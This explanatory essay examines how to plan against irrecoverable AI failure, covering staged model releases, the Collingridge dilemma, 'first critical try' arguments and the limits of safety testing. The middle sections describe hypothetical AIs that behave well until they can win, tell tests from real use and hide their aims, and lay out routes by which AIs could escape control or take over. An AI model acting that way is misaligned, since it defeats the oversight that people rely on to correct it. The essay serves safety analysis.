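# Planning against irrecoverable AI failure: when to rely on prediction and when on error tolerance

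## The choice between prediction and error tolerance

An irrecoverable failure is one after which those harmed can neither undo the damage nor try again. Engineers have rarely had to plan for one. They made boilers, bridges and aircraft safe largely by studying the ones that failed and building better ones, which works only if someone survives to study the failure. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to learn from it. A planner who takes that possibility seriously has to decide beforehand how much to rely on forecasts of what the system will do and how much effort to put into surviving a wrong forecast.

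In practice, the decision is usually about whether to release a particular new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which may be safe or dangerous. The company that trained it, or a regulator with power over the company, can release the model, release it in stages, or hold it back. OpenAI made all three choices within three months in 2026. In early September it released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users on launch day.

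In *AI #197*, the AI blogger thezvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was still the latest frontier model in early December. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as one where a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is also the first model released outside the company to meet OpenAI's High threshold for helping to improve AI itself, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

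### What the two approaches ask for

Prediction means forecasting how a system will behave and choosing the plan that is best if the forecast is right. For example, a developer tests a model, concludes that it will follow its instructions, and releases it. Error tolerance is the extent to which a plan still ends acceptably when the predictions behind it are wrong. OpenAI added some error tolerance in the autumn of 2026, when it briefly paused training of its most capable systems and, as Bloomberg reported, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. A model without internet access has fewer ways to do harm, whether or not anyone predicted its behaviour correctly.

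An example with invented numbers shows how prediction and error tolerance can lead to different plans. Let a full release be worth 1 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and let holding back be worth 0 either way. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of full release is (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 1%. A staged release gives half the benefit if the model is safe, and if it is dangerous, the developer notices trouble early and limits the loss to 10. Its expected value is therefore 0.5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. Suppose the developer's forecast puts *p* at 0.2% and the true figure is 3%.

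| Plan | Expected value if *p* = 0.2%, as forecast | Expected value if *p* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.80 | −2.03 |
| Staged release | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A planner who trusts the forecast releases the model to everyone, while one who doubts it gives up 0.32 to release in stages, a plan that stays worthwhile until *p* reaches almost 5%. Staging has this advantage only if the loss stops at 10. If a dangerous model can do its full damage while only a few organisations have it, staging gives up half the benefit without protecting anyone.

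The stage also has to last long enough for someone to notice problems. In November 2026, OpenAI released models for general sale with cyber capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. The models on general sale had tighter default restrictions, which made this a smaller step, but two weeks is still a short time to learn from a restricted group's use.

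A planner can also allow for error in a forecast by leaving a safety margin, which is the gap between the limit the planner sets and the point at which they expect harm. For example, if a developer expects a model to become dangerous at a score of 60 on a test of attack skills and stops widening access at 40, the margin is 20 points. That is enough if the forecast is 15 points too high, but not if it is 30 points too high.

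Sometimes people cannot agree on any source for a number like the 0.2% forecast. Deep uncertainty means that they cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on which outcomes are possible. The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are a mild example, because the testers at least had the same danger in mind. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed slight losses on one set of tasks and small gains on a harder set, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. If someone had asked the testers for the chance that the model would escape its developer's control, they might not have agreed on what that event would look like.

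The risk of catastrophe also accumulates over time, because a released model keeps running and other models follow it. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant *h* per month, the chance of catastrophe within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. At a rate of 0.1% a month, the chance is about 1.2% over a year and 11% over ten years.

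Risk accumulates in the same way over repeated releases. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, twelve of them in the last six weeks. If each had carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe across all 44 would have been 4.3%. Nobody has measured the real figure, but a risk that a developer calls negligible for one release may be serious over a few years of releases.

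### Three degrees of irreversibility

People use "irreversible" for harms of very different kinds, and much confusion follows from it.

Some harms are costly but can be undone quickly. If a company withdraws a model that its customers have built into their products, the customers lose money and have a difficult few weeks before they switch to something else. Other harms take generations to undo. If AI systems did so much of a society's skilled work that nobody trained as an engineer or a surgeon any more, people could rebuild those professions, but most of those who suffered the loss would not live to see it. Some harms can never be undone because nobody is able to act. Everyone may be dead, or the survivors may have no way to change their situation, for instance because AI systems control the means of doing so and resist correction.

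Only this last degree of failure is fully irrecoverable. Harm that lasts for generations comes close, because it is permanent for the people it affects, but their descendants can still repair it and learn from it.

The degree of irrecoverability describes the harm, and the act that caused the harm can be easier or harder to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. But the damage people do with those copies may be repairable. For example, defenders can patch software and banks can refund customers. An operator can also switch a model off in a second, but that can't undo any deaths it has already caused.

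The degrees of failure differ in whether the planner can learn from them, as well as in the size of the loss. After a recoverable mistake, the planner can use what it revealed to improve the next forecast, which offsets part of the loss. An irrecoverable failure may also produce plenty of information, but no one can use it. This is why the first critical try, the first time an AI system or a group of them can cause such a failure, differs from the tests that come before it. The figure of 100 in the table above leaves out this difference because it treats catastrophe as a large loss after which the planner can still make the next decision.

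### The two errors

A planner who is unsure whether a model is safe can err by stopping a safe model or by permitting a dangerous one. When safe and dangerous models can get the same test results, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose a test gives every model a danger score, and safe models score up to 60 while dangerous ones score 40 or more. Stopping only models that score above 60 lets through the dangerous ones that scored 50. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops those, but it also stops the safe models that scored 50. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify protective action before the science is settled, favors a lower threshold.

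GPT-6.2 shows this trade-off at the level of single requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions on high-risk requests. It admits that this blocks some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

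Reducing one error usually increases the other, but better evidence or a better-aimed safeguard can reduce both by shrinking the overlap between harmful and harmless cases. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra claimed that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than an earlier model and also refused fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version, a figure that appears in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That figure covers only one of the two errors, and a developer could reach it by loosening the rules.

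The everyday chat version of GPT-6.2 resists attempts to get round its rules better than before, but it refuses slightly more legitimate requests in tests on difficult questions, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

Another way to ease the trade-off between the two errors is to apply different safeguards to different users. As TecAdmin notes, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has verified and to certain enterprise customers. This lets a legitimate laboratory get answers that an anonymous user can't. How much this reduces both errors depends on how good the verification is.

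In all these cases, a developer sees enormous numbers of requests and can count how often the safeguards get them wrong. For the release decision itself, nobody can count how often a given kind of model causes an irrecoverable failure, and it is also hard to tell when a model has been held back needlessly. GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI prevented harm by holding it back or only delayed something useful by two months.

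### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the planner's difficulty in general terms. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Early on they can change it, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

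Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but whole societies had arranged themselves around driving. The philosopher Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge called the early situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. The two horns are therefore hard to separate, because the process that reveals the effects also makes the technology harder to control.

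Frontier AI seems to be moving along this path quickly. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean dependence, since a firm that sends many requests to one model may be able to switch to another in an afternoon, but giving up the technology altogether is much harder than switching suppliers.

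Collingridge had little hope for better forecasting of new technologies. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover and fix mistakes quickly and cheaply. His idea of a technology that is insensitive to error is the closest to error tolerance. With such a technology, people need little time to find and remedy a mistaken decision, and the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off. The practical advice that goes with this idea, as Genus and Stirling set it out, is to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones, even if that loses some economies of scale. Where nobody knows what it would cost to remedy a mistake, the advice is to choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if it turns out badly.

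Croy objects that this advice still requires prediction. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and developers with limited budgets have to decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge thought nobody could know early on. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could hardly have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy thinks most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. For example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car of 1990 far better than those of the first cars. He would have developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue, but would not require every technology to be easy to correct.

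The objection is a good one, and it applies to the staged release in the table, where the planner had to predict that the loss would stop at 10. But judging that a class of mistakes could be ruinous takes much less foresight than predicting which mistake will happen and when, and this rougher judgement is enough for some protective measures.

Irrecoverable failure is a bigger problem for Collingridge's remedy than Croy's criticism is. The remedy relies on people discovering a mistake and then correcting it, so it doesn't help if they can no longer act once they discover it. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's rule for such cases was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. AI developers do take small steps, releasing a new version every month or two. The important question is whether one of those steps could be irreversible even though it looks much like the one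 before it.

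## Why an advanced AI failure might allow no second attempt

People learned to deal with poisonous food, car accidents and influenza by trial and error, much as engineers learned from failed boilers and bridges. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why this method fails for what he called existential risks, in which a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People would have no chance to learn from such a disaster, so they have to foresee it and commit resources to preventing it.

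In one of Bostrom's examples, the makers of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, mistakenly give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

His point about trial and error follows almost directly from his definition, so it holds whether a danger is likely or remote. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have settled this by trial and error, because a bad result would have left no one to try again. But physicists could calculate the answer, and we now know that it was physically impossible. The case for worrying about AI therefore also requires that an AI could cause an irrecoverable failure and that people may be unable to learn enough beforehand to prevent it. Most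 of the disagreement is about the second claim.

### Three losses beyond repair

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of AI for about two decades. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) argues that people routinely underestimate how hard it is to succeed without a second attempt. His first examples are two spacecraft and a war.

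NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Nobody could replace the battery, but the engineers had foreseen this general kind of problem and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could not receive another update to fix the error, and the engineers never regained contact.

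NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, eleven months after launch and three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and chemistry, and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

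France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest because French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the German army got through in time to defeat them. Yudkowsky uses this case against people who say that humanity will have many tries at AI because it will build many AIs. France could lose the war only once, even though its soldiers could lose many small fights and learn from them.

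One commenter on the essay, citing military historians, pointed out that France built the forts to push the Germans into Belgium, where the main French army would meet them. The forts did this, but France then lost the battle. This correction weakens the argument only slightly, because the French plan still depended on a forecast that nobody could revise once it had failed.

A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky chose cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often a single attempt fails. As another commenter noted, Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion and won.

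In the discussion, a former aerospace engineer gave failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. The engineer thinks this was mostly because launches became less of a first attempt, as some companies launched many copies of one design and other builders bought parts that had already flown.

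### What survivable tests leave out

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier and safer attempts, and says that the Mars Observer probe would have failed much sooner if NASA had known less physics. His central claim is that people can only learn how to survive a dangerous AI from experiments that don't kill everyone when they fail. Those experiments involve AI that is too weak to kill everyone, but the conditions that matter involve AI that is strong enough to do so. In his words, "The distribution is inherently different not least because it is safe." The distribution here is the range of situations that the test results come from.

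He compares this to lending money. Someone repaying ten dollars shows little about whether they would repay a billion, because they can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing. An AI that reasons well could similarly work out that it can't yet win, and behave well until it can.

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, listed several possible differences between the tests and the conditions that matter in a comment on the essay. The first AI that could cause a catastrophe may have a different architecture or training process from earlier ones, and in rocketry even minor design changes have caused major problems that nobody foresaw.

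The AI may also be able to tell a test from real use. Kokotajlo imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that equals 1 during every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Much of the rest of the software depends on this variable, and nobody can read the code. A long series of successful tests would be weak evidence that the first flight with a crew would succeed.

An AI could also change after testing, even if it hid nothing during the tests. A developer might briefly test a few copies and then put a huge number to work on research, where they constantly exchange ideas and make discoveries. Some of those ideas could change the AI's goals. Kokotajlo likens this to running a car in a workshop for a day and then driving it for ten years through Texan dust and Canadian snow.

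### When a try is critical

The lack of a second attempt is not worrying by itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that any action is a "critical try" relative to some assumption. Someone who sips from a bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and if they are wrong, they won't be able to learn from the mistake. A small scientific experiment near a supervolcano is also a critical try, relative to the assumption that it won't set off a disastrous eruption. Neither case is alarming, because failure is so unlikely.

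The important questions are how likely failure is and how much people can learn about it beforehand. Carlsmith says people sometimes get complicated things right on the first try, as with the Moon landing, by working in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. He thinks the worry about AI is mainly that there may be no such conditions.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether "one-shot" means anything more than "irreversible", since extinction is always irreversible. A reply suggested calling an attempt critical if making it is itself likely to prevent further ones. An asteroid heading for Earth would kill everyone on impact, but if there is time for two missions to deflect it, the first can fail without preventing the second. But a superintelligence, once launched, could stop its makers from launching a better one.

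Carlsmith places the first critical try at the moment when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people are no longer protected by the AIs' inability to take over and are safe only as long as the AIs don't choose to. He distinguishes four ways AIs could gain this power.

| How AIs could gain decisive power | What a disaster would then require | Can people avoid giving AIs this power? |
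|---|---|---|
| One system could take over alone | That system tries to take over | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single system |
| Several systems could take over by coordinating | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Many systems could disempower people by each seeking power within a short period | They all do so at around the same time, with or without coordination | Harder still |
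| Many systems could disempower people by each seeking power over a long period | They all do so, but possibly months or years apart | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to respond |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no AI system can ever take over alone. This requires power to stay widely distributed and defensive technology to keep improving. It would be difficult to do this if one system could copy or improve itself fast enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

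People would probably use other AI systems to stop a single dangerous one, so systems that coordinate are a bigger problem. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose work nobody understands might take another AI that understands it. These systems can keep each other in check, but if they coordinate, they may be strong enough to take over. People could rely less on AI for defence by using other tools whose properties they can verify, or they could cut off the channels the systems might use to plan together. Carlsmith expects both measures to become difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

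AIs that can't communicate with each other could still try to seize power at around the same time. A war or natural disaster could give many of them the same reason to try, by making success easier. One system's attempt could also lead others to join in. If one AI escapes its developer's control six months before another, people may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins, but they might not if the gap is only a few days.

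Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. An AI's power to take over is a matter of degree, so there may be a series of models, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried. As an invented example, one model might have a 1% chance of success, the next 5% and the one after that 20%. A developer who sees these as three ordinary upgrades would have no obvious reason to stop at any of them.

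### The dispute over transfer

The phrase "first critical try" comes from Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He wrote that people must succeed on that try at alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that Yudkowsky blurred this claim with another, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments before the critical try. But the 2022 passage, which Carlsmith quotes, says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems.

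Yudkowsky asks whether experiments with weaker AIs will teach people enough, and nobody in the discussion claims that they teach nothing. One of his defenders compared this to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question.

The disagreement is about transfer, or how far lessons from survivable tests hold when failure would be irrecoverable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful new AI has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that would be fatal in critical use, and that developers fix every flaw they find in testing. We can then treat transfer as the chance that survivable tests reveal such a flaw.

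| Chance that tests reveal a fatal flaw | Chance of disaster in one critical try | Chance of disaster over five independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 88% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Developers learn from experiments in every row of the table, but the outcomes range from probable ruin to a small risk of it. Even 90% transfer leaves a serious risk if there are several critical tries.

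Sam Marks, an AI researcher who had earlier criticised Yudkowsky, argued in the discussion that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce it. People can study how weaker models go wrong, strengthen the world's defences, and have the models do useful research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker models, how well they use the time, and how closely those models resemble the stronger ones. Marks says the essay did not change his estimate of how useful this work would be, because it barely addresses the best reasons to expect it to help.

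One of those reasons, as another commenter summarised it, is that if a dangerous tendency appears early, researchers can study it in models too weak to do much harm. If it appears late, they can use AIs that don't have it yet to do a lot of safety research. This is a good argument, but it only shows that people will have opportunities to work on the problem. Lessons from an early version of a problem may not apply to a later one, and AIs may be much better at making their successors more capable than at making them safe.

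One commenter cited the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's point that nothing is truly unique, so people can usually learn something from similar cases. On this view, anyone who expects one step in AI development to be completely different from all earlier steps needs to give a specific reason.

Another commenter gave the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. This person would learn little by first testing a bomb a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large. Gradual progress makes later steps safer only if the earlier steps can reveal the danger.

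Both commenters are right. The first asked for specific reasons, and the most important one seems to me to be that an AI may be able to recognise a test. Yudkowsky says that the jump to superintelligence will obviously change conditions more than the Mars Observer's move from the laboratory to space did. That is plausible for an AI that hides its aims, since it could behave well until testing ends, which a leaking valve can't do. But developers can run far more experiments on AI models than NASA could run on a single probe, and the essay can't show how much those experiments make up for the difference.

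Kokotajlo gives rough numbers but admits he has no good method for estimating them. If people faced one critical try and their only problem was the usual over-optimism about their own projects, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. But he expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next. If two tries each carry an independent one-third chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. He adds that developers understand AI poorly, keep much of their work secret and are racing each other. If they keep racing on their current plans, he puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90%. His overall estimate of disaster is lower, because governments might agree on rules that change those conditions.

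He also describes two ways to make a critical try less dangerous, which correspond to prediction and error tolerance. Developers can make it less of a first try by running large, realistic tests that the AI can't distinguish from real use. They can make it less critical by adding independent safeguards and monitoring, and by giving AIs incentives to cooperate, so that a mistake about the AI's aims is less likely to end in catastrophe. Testing needs high transfer, while the second approach can work with lower transfer if the safeguards hold up when people depend on them.

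### A catastrophe that builds up

The argument so far assumes that some AI, or group of AIs, becomes able to take over. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that people could lose control without this happening, by starting a process that they can't or won't stop. For example, AI assistants might speed up research tenfold, and the commenter had heard no principled plan for controlling the resulting system as a whole.

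In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, where a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Unstable markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other, and regional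 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout sets off the collapse, but it is fatal only because of earlier events. A society with stable markets and trusted institutions might have recovered from the same attack. Thousands of companies and governments in this story make ordinary decisions, most of which would be harmless alone, and nobody could recognise their own decision as the first critical try.

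Lessons from early disruptions can carry over poorly to later ones even if no AI ever deceives anyone. By surviving the early ones, people learn how a fairly healthy society recovers, which may be of little help in predicting what will happen once several of the systems they relied on have stopped working. The possible loss of these systems also makes having a long time to respond less reassuring, because people must still be able to respond when the time comes.

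The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but the world's economies also recovered from it. A collapse like the one she describes might take generations to repair and still be recoverable.

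However, a gradual loss could be permanent even without a collapse. Bostrom used the word "whimpers" for futures in which an advanced civilisation slowly and permanently loses almost everything people value.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh wants central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She answers the objection that accumulative effects are too complex to track by arguing that their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. Vredenburgh builds on her distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* and suggests that many people in AI safety debates leave out gradual routes to disaster because of how they picture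 its causes.

### Observations that would show high or low transfer

Nobody can directly test how well lessons carry over to conditions in which a failure would kill everyone, but people can measure transfer across smaller steps, such as from one model to the next. Before training a new model, a developer could write down how it expects the model to misbehave and which safeguards it expects to keep working. It would be evidence of high transfer if these forecasts were usually right, even after large changes in design or training, and of low transfer if new models kept misbehaving in ways that nobody had seen signs of in earlier ones. The commenter who raised forecasting research said it would be important evidence if safety researchers at the leading companies thought they learned a great deal from model to model.

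Developers can also compare tests with real use. Test results are more likely to carry over if a model behaves the same way with or without signs that it is being tested, and if one copy working for an hour behaves much like a thousand copies working together for a month. They are less likely to carry over if problems appear mainly in long tasks, in large groups of models or when the model appears to detect no monitoring. Good test results would be especially misleading if a model trained to stop misbehaving stopped only in situations it recognised as tests.

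A failed attempt by an AI to escape or gain power would also be informative, depending on what people did next. If researchers found out why the model tried, and their remedy also worked on later, stronger models, the lesson would have transferred. But one commenter feared that companies would treat early attempts as ordinary security problems and improve their security without learning the more important lesson about what the AI was trying to do. The attempts would then seem to stop until an AI was capable enough to get past the improved security.

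For accumulative risks, a useful measure is how long societies take to recover from similar shocks. If a country recovers from a cyberattack on its banks in two days but needs two weeks to recover from a similar attack three years later, the first recovery has become a poor guide to how quickly the country will recover next time.

Evidence that lessons don't carry over from one AI model to the next can be more conclusive than evidence that they do. If a safeguard works on one model and fails on the next, the lesson did not carry over at that step. A long run of correct forecasts would be encouraging, but all of them would be about AIs that could not have taken over if they had tried, so forecasts might still fail for an AI that could.

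## How far prediction can be relied on

A planner who relies on prediction alone for an irrecoverable risk needs an acceptably low estimate of the probability of disaster and good reason to believe it. Engineers estimate this probability by running a system many times and counting the failures, or by reasoning from what they know about how it works. Both methods work well for ordinary risks but are hard to rely on when the acceptable probability is tiny.

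### What a clean test record proves

A system with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate consistent with the record by the usual 95% standard. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise mistake a record of no complications for an absence of risk. A surgeon who has operated 100 times without a death can rule out death rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

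Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number required to about 4.7 million.

An AI developer can run three million short tests on a chatbot, but customers will use it far more often than that. To keep the chance of catastrophe over *N* uses below 1%, the failure rate per use must be below 0.01/*N*. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes 300*N* clean trials, or 300 for every use. Releasing the model to fewer people doesn't change this ratio.

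Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

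Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

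In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run without failure for a time *t*₀, the chance of it running without failure for a further time *t* is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. Someone with strong reasons to trust the program beforehand can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, a person who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a million must already more or less believe that claim before testing.

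Testing also becomes less productive as it goes on, because it reveals the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini found that making one command and control system run 3.7 times as long between failures had taken nearly twelve times as much total testing. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

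The limits differ between kinds of software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's calculations show that testing would be easiest for a system that rarely receives input. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the aircraft standard. A rarely used emergency system might come close to this. A general-purpose AI model is at the other extreme because people use it constantly.

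Faster computers have since made much larger simulated tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back after two decades, argues that this shifts the doubt to other questions, such as whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong is reliable. An unreliable checker is a serious weakness in tests of AI. If a model hides a flaw in a long piece of code and the checker misses it, the developer records a success. The count of successful tests also starts again with each new version, unless the developer has good evidence that the change did no harm.

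### When the argument itself is wrong

People can sometimes avoid trials by working out from theory that a disaster can't happen, as physicists did with the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But the reasoning may contain an unnoticed mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this matters when the claimed risk is very small.

An argument for safety is either sound or flawed, so a disaster *D* can happen in two ways that exclude each other. The argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway, or the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. The probability of each is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of disaster there, and the total is their sum:

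P(*D*) = P(*D* | sound) × P(sound) + P(*D* | flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives only P(*D* | sound), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk of disaster is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so the total risk is about 10,000 times the figure in the report.

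Claiming an even smaller risk hardly changes the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Using that number in the formula instead of one in a billion still gives a total of one in 100,000.

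A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider used about 30 steps to estimate that one type of risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a gap in its safety argument. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. When the researchers corrected for this,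 the estimated risk fell, so the mistake was harmless.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Their example of a modelling error is Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that its designers expected about 6 megatons and it released 15. The bomb contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers thought that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. They had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

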